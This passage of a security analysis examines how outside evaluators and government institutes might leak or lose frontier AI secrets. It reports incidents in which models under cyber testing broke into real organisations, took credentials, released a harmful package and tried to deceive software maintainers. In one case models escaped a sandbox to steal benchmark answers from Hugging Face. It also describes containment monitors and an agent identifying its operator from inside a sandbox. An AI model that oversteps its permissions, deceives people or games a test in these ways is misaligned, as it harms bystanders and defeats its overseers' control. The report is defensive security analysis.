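Hurel and colleagues put general facts about the training data at AL2 on their scale and the data itself at AL3. In practice, an evaluator such as METR may learn confidential details from developers without having white-box access.

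Limits on outgoing data don't help here. At 500 words a page, a 100-page report takes up about 300 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would allow more than 30,000 such reports through daily.

Developers have to control who reads what. They can show a document only to the people who need it for a particular test, or let evaluators read it on the company's premises without taking a copy. They can divide the material so that no single evaluator sees the whole recipe. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contracts that stop evaluators from using what they learn to compete with the developer. A contract may deter an evaluator that has a reputation to lose, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Nor can anyone make an evaluator's staff forget what they have read. (The case that Hurel and colleagues cite for this kind of theft involved a former Google employee, not an evaluator.)

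### Accounts left open after a test

An evaluator's access should end when the test ends. If someone forgets to close the account, a thief who finds it can do everything the evaluator could, with more time. The thief is also less likely to be noticed, because the evaluator's staff have moved on to other work and probably won't spot requests they didn't make.

Theft can happen at any level of access. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk as medium for ordinary queries and high where an evaluator can change the model, connect tools to it or work on the servers that run it. They rate server access as high risk because it is the hardest kind to detect and withdraw.

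Extra time helps a thief most when the theft is slow. Suppose a thief has hijacked a session that can read the weights on the developer's servers, and can copy out the same maximum of 10 gigabytes a day. A test of 20 working days lasts four weeks, long enough to take 280 gigabytes, which is nearly twice the size of the compressed copy but well short of the full terabyte. If the account stays open for 100 days, the thief can take the whole file uncompressed.

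The remedies are simple and cheap. Developers can issue credentials that expire automatically on the last day of the test, work through a checklist when it ends and search regularly for inactive accounts. However, some tests have no clear end. CAISI's agreements, for example, cover testing before and after a model's release, so CAISI may have a good reason to keep an account. A developer could still set an expiry date and renew the access when the next test begins.

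## What has gone wrong with outside access so far?

Outsiders with approved access have leaked model weights at least twice: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a compressed version of a Mistral model in January 2024. In other cases, people misused a contractor's login, contractors exposed documents, and models under test attacked real computer systems. Other incidents have probably never been made public. Companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models, as Hurel and colleagues point out, and no general scheme exists for reporting them.

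### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta began sending LLaMA's files, including its weights, to outside researchers it had approved, rather than keeping the model on its own servers and letting them query it. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors, made worse by weak protections. They cite a June 2023 letter from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to Meta's chief executive about the company's failure to restrict access to the model and its underlying data and software. Anyone with an approved copy could pass it on, and so could anyone who got into that person's computer, so the leak did not require a break-in at Meta.

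LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, so the size of today's models would not have prevented a leak of this kind.

Meta could not recall the leaked copies of LLaMA. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, so it no longer had secret weights to protect in its open models. The leading developers of closed models instead gave outsiders access only through APIs. The LLaMA case is strong evidence against giving weights to many people, but it has little bearing on evaluators who never receive a copy.

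A model can leak through a single recipient. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. In tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

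A small group of other people got in on the same day. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they collected information about unreleased models. Bloomberg first reported the access two weeks later, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises its account. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

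The group had to guess the address, which suggests that nobody had assigned Mythos to the worker for a test. If so, the login gave access to more than the job required, and restricting it to the models assigned to the worker would have kept the group out. Keeping the address secret added little protection once somebody knew how Anthropic named things.

The group had been using Mythos regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story, and Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks so it wouldn't be detected. Nobody has reported that it took any model weights, and this kind of login would not normally give access to them.

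Anthropic said it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that Anthropic did not name the vendor. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public.

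Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the intrusion from Bloomberg. If so, neither Anthropic nor the contractor had detected two weeks of regular use by strangers. A developer can monitor an account and close it, but Anthropic seems not to have used that advantage here until a journalist contacted it.

How much blame belongs to evaluators is less clear. News reports say only that the contractor "evaluates" Anthropic's models, which could mean testing them for dangerous abilities or simply rating their answers. Evaluators were also a small part of the crowd. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a leak "was bound to happen". (He also inferred that China must already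 have got in, but offered no evidence for it.)

### Documents exposed at contractors

The Mercor breach mattered because the group also had a login, which is of limited use to someone who can't find the model. The breach exposed facts about how Anthropic had arranged its systems in the past, which could help the group find the model but would have been of little use without the login. A contractor deciding how carefully to guard a dull technical document can't know what else a thief already has.

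In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Surge AI, another contractor, had mistakenly left a folder open to anyone on the internet. The folder contained guidance on which websites Surge's gig workers should use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues mention no sign that anyone misused the guidance.

A list of websites is a small part of a training recipe and would hardly help a rival on its own. Both companies supply human work for training models, and neither leak came from a safety test. The leaks are still relevant to evaluators, who store far more sensitive documents, because anyone can read an open folder without special skill, and its owner may not notice.

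### Two attacks on METR

METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reports two attempts by outsiders to get into its systems. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed the parts of METR's network that anyone on the internet can reach. They tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint (an address where programs can request data) that METR had exposed by mistake.

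METR investigated with its security consultants and believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case. It called both incidents near-misses and put more money into security.

The stolen key opened only models that anyone can pay to use. If it had opened an unreleased model, the thief would have had the same kind of access as the Discord group. The thief may have known nothing about METR's work, since the free computing is reason enough to steal a key. The attempt in May is harder to dismiss because the attackers looked for internal data and found an opening that METR didn't know it had left. METR had access to four developers' strongest internal models in February and March that year, so an attacker who got further could have found a lot.

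### Irregular's open connection

In the summer of 2026, some AI models broke into real organisations while being tested. They were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a cybersecurity contractor, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The models' developers believed that the exercises ran without internet access, and told the models so. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, and the models mistook the organisations for part of the exercise.

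On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found six in which a Claude model had got into real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs affected three organisations. At one of them, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a harmful software package that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

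Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither knew it was live. Anthropic lists precautions that might have caught the problem: checking every route to the internet before testing, watching the logs during the tests, and reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a batch that the first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

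Other developers had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website, whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed an incident in early August. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined that week to say whether any more of its clients were affected. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during tests in May. According to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular then acknowledged that all four developers' incidents came from a single issue and that it had told them about it in late July.

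EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said nobody had configured the isolation controls for these tests and that the company corrected this the same day. Nobody noticed the connection until a customer did, about six months after the earliest known break-in.

In each of these incidents, something that should have stayed inside a test environment got out, but nobody stole a model. Anthropic's tests ran on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and none of the published accounts mentions weights.

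The incidents do reveal a weakness that a thief could use. To stop stolen data from leaving, a defender has to know which connections lead out and monitor them. Irregular and its customers did neither for months, while models used the connection to attack strangers. An intruder already on those machines could probably have sent out test data by the same route. But an open connection to the internet doesn't by itself let anyone in, and the incidents aren't evidence of how well Irregular protects its logins, stored results or offices. The developers also bear some responsibility, since they could have checked the environment themselves. The shared supplier may be the most worrying detail where theft is concerned, because one mistake at one contractor affected four competing developers at once.

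### The UK AISI's July incident

The UK's AISI deliberately gave models internet access while comparing two cyber ranges, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, models took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

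The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the model's actions within minutes. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

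AISI gives several reasons for what happened. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so solving them by the intended route appeared impossible to the model. It had not told the models how they could use the internet. It had also judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and did not reconsider soon enough. All its other evaluations already had finer controls on network traffic.

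The one-hour response is encouraging as a test of defences against theft, because staff who can withdraw access to a model that quickly could do the same to an intruder they had spotted. The three days before the alert are less encouraging, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The model was detected through a kind of traffic that looks suspicious on almost any network, and a careful thief would have used something less conspicuous.

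The barrier between the test machines and AISI's other systems held, but no model tried to get through it, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong it is.

AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after containing it, according to OpenAI. The delay did little harm because AISI had already stopped the runs. Six days would have been a long time for OpenAI not to know if a person had been using its model through a stolen account.

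### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new conditions. Every organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out:

- The test runs in a hardened, isolated environment, which by default has no outside connection except to the model's API. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation and keeps the API keys outside the environment.
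- Before testing starts, the evaluator has the model look for ways out, under close human supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
- The instructions tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is an order, whereas "you do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

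Anthropic wrote these rules to keep models inside their test environments, but some of them also make theft harder. Permitting only one connection gives an intruder fewer ways to send data out. Storing the API keys elsewhere means that someone who takes over a test machine doesn't automatically get a key to the model. The rules would not have stopped the Mythos Preview case, in which strangers used a valid login and never needed a test environment. They also don't cover evaluators who work on other subjects, such as biology or deception.

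Anthropic concedes that its security work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". From April 2026, it cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights, and blocked all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Before July, it watched some high-risk tests as they happened, but for the rest it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

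OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including how it identifies risky evaluations, how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects for isolation, monitoring and the handling of credentials. It also promised clearer processes for reporting and escalating incidents. The measures on credentials and incident reporting are the most directly relevant to theft. Irregular paused the affected tests, added safeguards and began a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely.

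AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. On 1 October it reported that it had made all three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that most evaluations could resume. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this a first phase. AISI went about two months without its most dangerous tests, while developers were releasing new models every few weeks. Six weeks later it was running GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range with the safeguards off.

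Several reviews followed. In late October, AISI (2026) published its own study of the models' behaviour, arguing that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI and Anthropic both asked METR for an independent review. METR's president, Chris Painter, also testified at a US Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026). By then, METR had scanned its own evaluations and found no evidence of a model hacking outsiders.

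These reviews also create new outside access. The review Anthropic discussed with METR included all the transcripts and some use of the models involved. Those transcripts show how models got into real organisations, so METR would have to protect them too. The trade is reasonable, since METR's request led Anthropic to find the fourth break-in, but it means that a failure at one evaluator left another with more to protect.

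### Developers' own failures

The best-documented theft of algorithmic secrets was by a developer's employee, not an outside evaluator. In February 2025 the US Department of Justice brought expanded charges of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets against a former Google engineer, accusing him of taking information about the hardware and software behind the data centres where Google trains its AI models. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Hurel and colleagues could not tell whether the theft had helped anyone to replicate a model. Engineers who build these systems need such information every day, but few outside evaluators ever see it.

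OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is the closest comparison to the failures at Irregular and AISI, because it also began with a cyber test. OpenAI was running an internal benchmark on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and had reduced their refusals of hacking requests. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a program that fetched software packages from outside. The models found an unknown flaw in that program, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers. OpenAI (2026) says its security team noticed the unusual activity. Hugging Face had separately detected and stopped the intrusion.

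OpenAI then imposed strict controls on its infrastructure, although these slowed its research. It shut down the prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI work out what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research agreed to assess the models' behaviour.

This failure was worse than the ones at the evaluators in one respect, because the models gained extra permissions and moved from machine to machine inside the network of a company that holds the weights of frontier models. OpenAI has reported no loss of weights, but a human intruder would try to move through a network in much the same way. The incident also shows that isolation can fail even when it is set up as intended. Irregular's models used a route out that was already open, while OpenAI's had to find a flaw that the software's own maker didn't know about. An evaluator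 with a small security team can fix the first problem with a checklist, but it may be no better able than OpenAI to prevent the second.

Anthropic's own security has had lapses too. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Fortune first learned of Mythos from a database that anyone could open. In October 2026, researchers at the firm Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They saw some sales, personnel and IT records, including pay details and staff messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

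Comparing the number of cases on each side would be misleading because developers hold more that is worth stealing, employ more people and probably attract more attackers, and both sides choose what to disclose. Most of the known losses through outsiders needed little skill, and journalists or customers often found the problem before the organisation responsible did.

| What was exposed | Case | Who had the access | How it came to light |
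|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | LLaMA, 2023 | Researchers approved by Meta | The files appeared on BitTorrent |
| Compressed weights | Mistral model, January 2024 | An early-access customer | Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak |
| Algorithmic secrets | Google's AI data centres | A Google engineer | A US criminal case |
| Part of a training recipe | Surge AI's open folder, 2025 | A contractor for training data | Business Insider found the folder |
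| Details that helped to locate a model | Mercor breach | A company that recruits AI trainers | Bloomberg's report on Mythos Preview |
| Use of an unreleased model | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A worker at a contractor that evaluates models | Bloomberg's report |
| Use of public models | Stolen API key, March 2026 | METR | METR disclosed it |
| A developer's business records | Anthropic's internal systems, October 2026 | Researchers at Cathedral | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral's report |
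| Other organisations' systems | Irregular's tests, January to July 2026 | Models from four developers | Anthropic's search of its test records |
| Other people's accounts and projects | UK AISI's test, July 2026 | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Hugging Face's systems and benchmark answers | OpenAI's internal test, July 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Security teams at both companies |

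## How well do government bodies protect what they are given?

A developer's secrets are unlikely to be safer on a government institute's ordinary office or cloud systems than with the developer, but they may well be safer on a classified network. The evidence is indirect, because the auditors quoted below examined the institutes' parent departments or government as a whole, not AISI or CAISI.

### What auditors found in Britain

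AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it may share the weaknesses of other British departments. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, found that departments were poor at several basic tasks in 2024, including tracking their equipment, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to them.

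According to the National Audit Office, a UK government scheme called GovAssure reviewed 72 IT systems in 35 departments in its first year. Independent assessors examined 58 critical systems in 2024 and found significant gaps, according to the office's report *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. Departments ran at least 228 outdated systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were. One in three cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and in several departments more than half were vacant.

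The government had aimed to harden its most important functions against attack by 2025, but *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns* (Trendall, 2025) reported that it would miss that target. The National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025), a guide for departments' audit committees published in October, again warned of significant gaps. The guide draws on the January findings, so it adds little evidence about what had changed since.

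Some of this probably doesn't apply to AISI, which was founded in 2023 and is unlikely to run decades-old software. The shortage of security staff is more worrying, because AISI competes with AI companies for the same specialists, and the companies can presumably pay them more.

### What auditors found in the United States

CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, scores its cybersecurity from 1 to 5 on five tasks: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. Only a 4 or a 5 counts as effective. In fiscal year 2024 the department scored 3 for recovery and 2 for the other four tasks, according to the inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025). The scores were the same as the year before, and those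 for identifying risks and responding to attacks had fallen since 2022. Officials in the department's central IT office also reported a 35% staffing shortfall.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department's Vulnerability Reporting and Resolution Program* (2025) tested how well the department fixes flaws that outside researchers report. The auditors took 71 reports that the department had closed and tried to reproduce each flaw. They reproduced 14 (20%), five in the original place and nine elsewhere on the same website. The department had left 22 of its websites off the list of sites that researchers were allowed to test, and the auditors found potential vulnerabilities on 18 of them. They also found a password to one bureau's system on a public website.

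The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management Hinder the Department's Enterprise Cybersecurity* found that NIST did not consistently control or thoroughly test changes to the system behind the department's security-monitoring programme. The auditors judged the system itself relatively secure. The lapses are mildly embarrassing because NIST writes the cybersecurity framework that the inspector general draws on for the scores, but they don't show that CAISI stores developers' secrets badly.

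The scores are also old. Fiscal year 2024 ended in September 2024, well before CAISI's May 2026 agreements. The inspector general began a new department-wide evaluation in April 2026 (Scott, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2026 FISMA Compliance Evaluation*).

CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). With a budget that small, it probably relies on NIST and the department for much of its IT, which makes the department's scores more relevant. AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, so it can more easily afford its own security staff.

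No public auditor scores AI developers in this way, so they have no scores to compare with the government's. The audits make government look worse partly because it publishes its failings. OpenAI and Anthropic also had security failures in 2026.

### Stolen emails at the bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises about 1,000 US banks and collects confidential information about their finances and security. In May 2023, hackers took over a service account (one used by software, not a person) in the OCC's Microsoft email system. Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) reports that the account had administrator powers but no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

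The hackers could read the OCC's email for about 20 months. They accessed more than 100 email accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, and roughly 150,000 emails, Banking Dive reports. The OCC did not detect them until Microsoft warned it on 11 February 2025 that the service account was interacting with staff mailboxes in unusual ways. The OCC confirmed the intrusion the next day and disabled the account, according to its letter to bank chief executives (OCC 2025).

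On 26 February, OCC (2025) announced the incident and said there was "no indication of any impact to the financial sector at this time". Six weeks later OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

Some banks stopped trusting the regulator's systems. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY paused electronic sharing with the OCC. Bank officials feared that the stolen emails described weaknesses in the banks' own defences. Bank of America reportedly sent its information through channels it considered safer, while Citigroup changed nothing, according to The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*.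 A source told Banking Dive that Citi had not usually emailed classified information anyway.

In June 2025, four financial trade groups asked the US Treasury for reforms in *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (SIFMA, 2025). They complained that some examiners kept asking for sensitive data through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating. The OCC requires banks to report serious incidents within 36 hours but has no such deadline itself. The groups wanted regulators to report a breach to the affected firms within 72 hours.

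The groups mainly proposed that firms keep their most sensitive data on their own systems. Examiners would read it on site or on a company computer that limits copying, downloading and printing. The groups have an interest in lighter supervision, and in the same letter they asked for fewer overlapping examinations. But they are right that when a regulator holds files on many firms, a thief can look for all of them in one place. AI developers already follow much of this advice by keeping model weights on their own servers.

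The OCC's emails most resemble the documents that developers give an institute, such as safeguard designs, lists of known weaknesses and release plans. The breach suggests that an intruder could collect such documents for months if staff emailed them. It provides little evidence about the risk to model weights, which nobody would send by email.

AI developers can also withdraw more easily than banks. JPMorgan could change how it sent information, but it still had to answer to its supervisor. An AI developer can decline to share its next model, unless the European Commission uses Article 92.

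The OCC has since improved its defences. It hired two more security firms and began aligning its own controls with those it examines at banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). It also reports a Level 4 rating in its fiscal year 2025 security audit, higher than any of the Commerce Department's scores. But when that fiscal year began in October 2024, hackers were still reading the OCC's email, and nobody noticed for another four months. Audit scores measure how well an organisation manages its security in general, so an organisation can score well and still have a single unprotected account that allows great damage.

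### The chemical-security breach

The other case involved CISA, the American agency that advises other organisations on cybersecurity. Chemical plants used its Chemical Security Assessment Tool to report which dangerous chemicals they stored, where their defences were weak and how they planned to protect themselves. The tool also held personal details of people the government was screening for links to terrorism.

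In January 2024 an intruder got into CISA's systems through a flaw in a remote-access device made by Ivanti. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chemical Facilities Warned of Possible Data Exfiltration Following CISA Breach* describes the flaw as a zero-day, meaning that attackers began using it before Ivanti had a fix. Chinese state hackers and others were exploiting flaws in Ivanti's products at about the same time, but CISA did not identify the intruder.

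The intruder installed a webshell, a program that accepts commands over the web, and used it several times over two days. On 26 January, three days after the break-in began, CISA noticed suspicious activity and took the system offline. CISA had encrypted all the data in the tool and kept the keys outside the intruder's access. CISA (2024) told the companies involved that its investigators found no sign that anyone had copied data or moved beyond the Ivanti device.

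CISA still couldn't rule out theft, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and it notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. Its letter is dated 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion. CISA had no contact details for the people it had screened, so it had to ask the organisations to tell them.

Much of the information did not need to be there. The programme behind the tool expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*, but six months later the system still held submissions going back to 2007.

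An evaluator's archive of ways to bypass safeguards is similar, since it records several companies' weaknesses. Old entries would usually be less dangerous than old records of a chemical plant's weaknesses, because a filter is quicker to fix than a fence or a storage tank. An institute can reduce the risk further by deleting test records it no longer needs and storing encryption keys separately from the files they unlock.

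Encryption would not have protected the OCC's emails, however, because the hackers used an account that was allowed to open the mailboxes, and the system would have decrypted the messages for them. An institute therefore also has to limit what each account can access, and notice when an account is being used to read much more than usual.

Regulators in other fields have had trouble restricting access to confidential information. The four trade groups cite an inspector general's review of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after a 2023 breach. The bureau did not properly restrict access to the confidential information it collects from the firms it supervises, and had no defined process for telling those firms when it lost their information.

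### What governments have that companies lack

Governments have counter-intelligence services, whose job is to find foreign spies and disrupt their work. These services can warn an institute about a threat that no company would know of, and use secret information to judge how serious it is. AISI similarly argues for government testing on the grounds that state-backed evaluators can use national-security knowledge that others lack.

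Governments can also prosecute officials who leak classified material, even if they weren't paid or working for a foreign power. People who steal from companies can be convicted too, as the former Google engineer was. But a private evaluator that catches an employee leaking a confidential document may only be able to sue for breach of contract.

Government bodies' biggest advantage is the classified network. The intruders at the OCC and CISA both got in through internet-facing systems, which would not have worked on a network with no internet connection. However, a classified network protects only what an institute keeps on it. The OCC is part of a government with formidable intelligence services, yet hackers stayed in its systems for 20 months. Most known AI testing takes place outside classified networks, so the secrets involved are roughly as well protected as the institute's everyday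 systems.

### What UK AISI does about its own security

AISI publishes more about its security than most evaluators do. In April 2026 its engineers placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software, on AISI's research platform. Despite measures to prevent this, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of one of its operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An intruder who took over the same sandbox could presumably have learned the same things and used the operator's name to choose whom to trick.

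AISI reports on its blog that in early July it used frontier models to search its research platform for mistakes in the cloud settings. That search might not have prevented the incident three weeks later, because AISI had given the models internet access on purpose.

AISI's willingness to publish its failures is a good sign, and better evidence than its description of itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". But its posts are mainly about keeping models contained, so a developer that wants to know how AISI stores logins and transcripts would have to ask, and could reasonably want an independent audit too.

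AISI is also helping to develop better protection for weights. In January 2026 it announced a joint research programme with DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre, which the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes. The programme has eight possible areas of research, including:

- controls that make it harder to copy a model's weights without permission;
- machines that can prove which software and weights they are running;
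- hardware that keeps data protected even while a program is using it;
- monitoring of the fast links between AI chips, to catch data on its way out;
- ways to stop a model's answers from revealing too much about the model itself.

The government first asked companies and universities to submit up to five pages of ideas each by the end of February 2026, and planned to use the responses to choose small technical trials. The programme is meant for data centres that train and run frontier models, and one aim is to persuade developers that Britain is a safe place to put them. If it succeeds, developers might be willing to place model weights on British machines for testing. It will do less about stolen logins, which are a more immediate problem for AISI.

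### Sharing between national institutes

By November 2024, ten governments or groups of governments had joined a network of AI safety institutes, according to AISI. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, develops common testing methods and has run joint exercises. China has its own institute but was not a founding member.

Most of what the members are known to share would be of little use to a thief. AISI's agreement with Australia, for example, covers research findings and good practice in testing. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model whose weights are public.

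AISI announced in April 2024 that the British and American institutes had agreed to test models together, exchange staff and share access to models as well as research. Later that year, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes can share access to a model while using separate logins, which would let the developer tell which login an intruder has stolen and close it without stopping the other institute's work.

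Other members don't seem to get access to unreleased models just by belonging to the network. The Star reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, so a weakly defended institute elsewhere would have had no Mythos login to leak.

The danger would grow if members began to pass around transcripts or lists of ways past safeguards. Suppose that two institutes hold the same file and each has a 1% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 2%. If they send a copy to a third institute with a 10% chance, the total rises to nearly 12%:

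1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.118

The figures are invented and hold only if losses are independent, but they show how one weak member can add more risk than all the strong ones together. A developer can guard against this by requiring institutes to ask before passing anything on, and by giving material directly to each institute whose security it has checked.

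## Do foreign intelligence services target evaluators and academics?

British and American officials say that foreign intelligence services try to recruit academics and think-tank staff. Suspected state hackers have also sent malicious emails to an AI developer's employees. No public case shows a foreign service attacking an AI evaluator. METR has described attacks by outsiders, but at least some of the attackers apparently wanted money.

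### Why a small organisation could interest a spy

An evaluator can have access to several developers' secrets at once, and often says so publicly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the four developers that gave the nonprofit "unprecedented access to models and information". METR has a good reason to publish this, since readers can't judge its findings without knowing what it saw. But a spy can use the same list to identify METR as a target, and can find people to approach in the bylines of research papers.

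A government would also want evaluators' results even if it had no plan to copy a model. These show how well a model can hack or help make weapons, sometimes before its release. A foreign intelligence service could use the results to judge what a rival state will soon be able to do.

Evaluators have few staff to guard against foreign spying. By the end of July 2026, METR had hired a security lead but was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer. According to The Star, AISI had roughly 100 employees in total in May, some of whom came from British intelligence agencies. Their experience should help AISI protect itself, but foreign services may also be interested in them for reasons unrelated to AI.

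Researchers also talk to strangers as part of their job, when they answer questions about their papers, speak at conferences and advise officials they have never met. In their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain algorithmic secrets. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence (getting secrets from people) as highly feasible for attackers at all five capability levels, including the lowest.

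An intelligence service may still have better options than attacking an evaluator. Evaluators rarely hold weights, and developers often release a model to the public soon after the test, so a service that only wants to use a strong model can wait a few weeks and open an account. A service has more reason to attack an evaluator if it wants confidential documents or a model with reduced safeguards, because it can't buy either.

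### Malicious emails to AI researchers

The best-documented case dates from May 2024. A *Security Brief* from Proofpoint, an American email-security company, describes a phishing campaign that used deceptive emails to get people to open a harmful attachment. It targeted fewer than 10 people, all of whom appeared to be connected to a single leading American AI organisation. The sender used a free email account, wrote about an AI tool and showed interest in being put in touch with "technical personnel". Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a harmless document while a program called SugarGh0st installed itself. The program could then record what they typed and let the attacker control the computer.

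In October 2024 OpenAI confirmed that such emails had been sent to some of its employees. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment had the same name as the one Proofpoint found, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email, so the two companies are almost certainly describing the same campaign.

OpenAI's filters blocked the emails sent to work accounts. The attackers also wrote to personal accounts, which a company's filters don't normally cover. OpenAI says the attempts failed, and neither company reports any theft.

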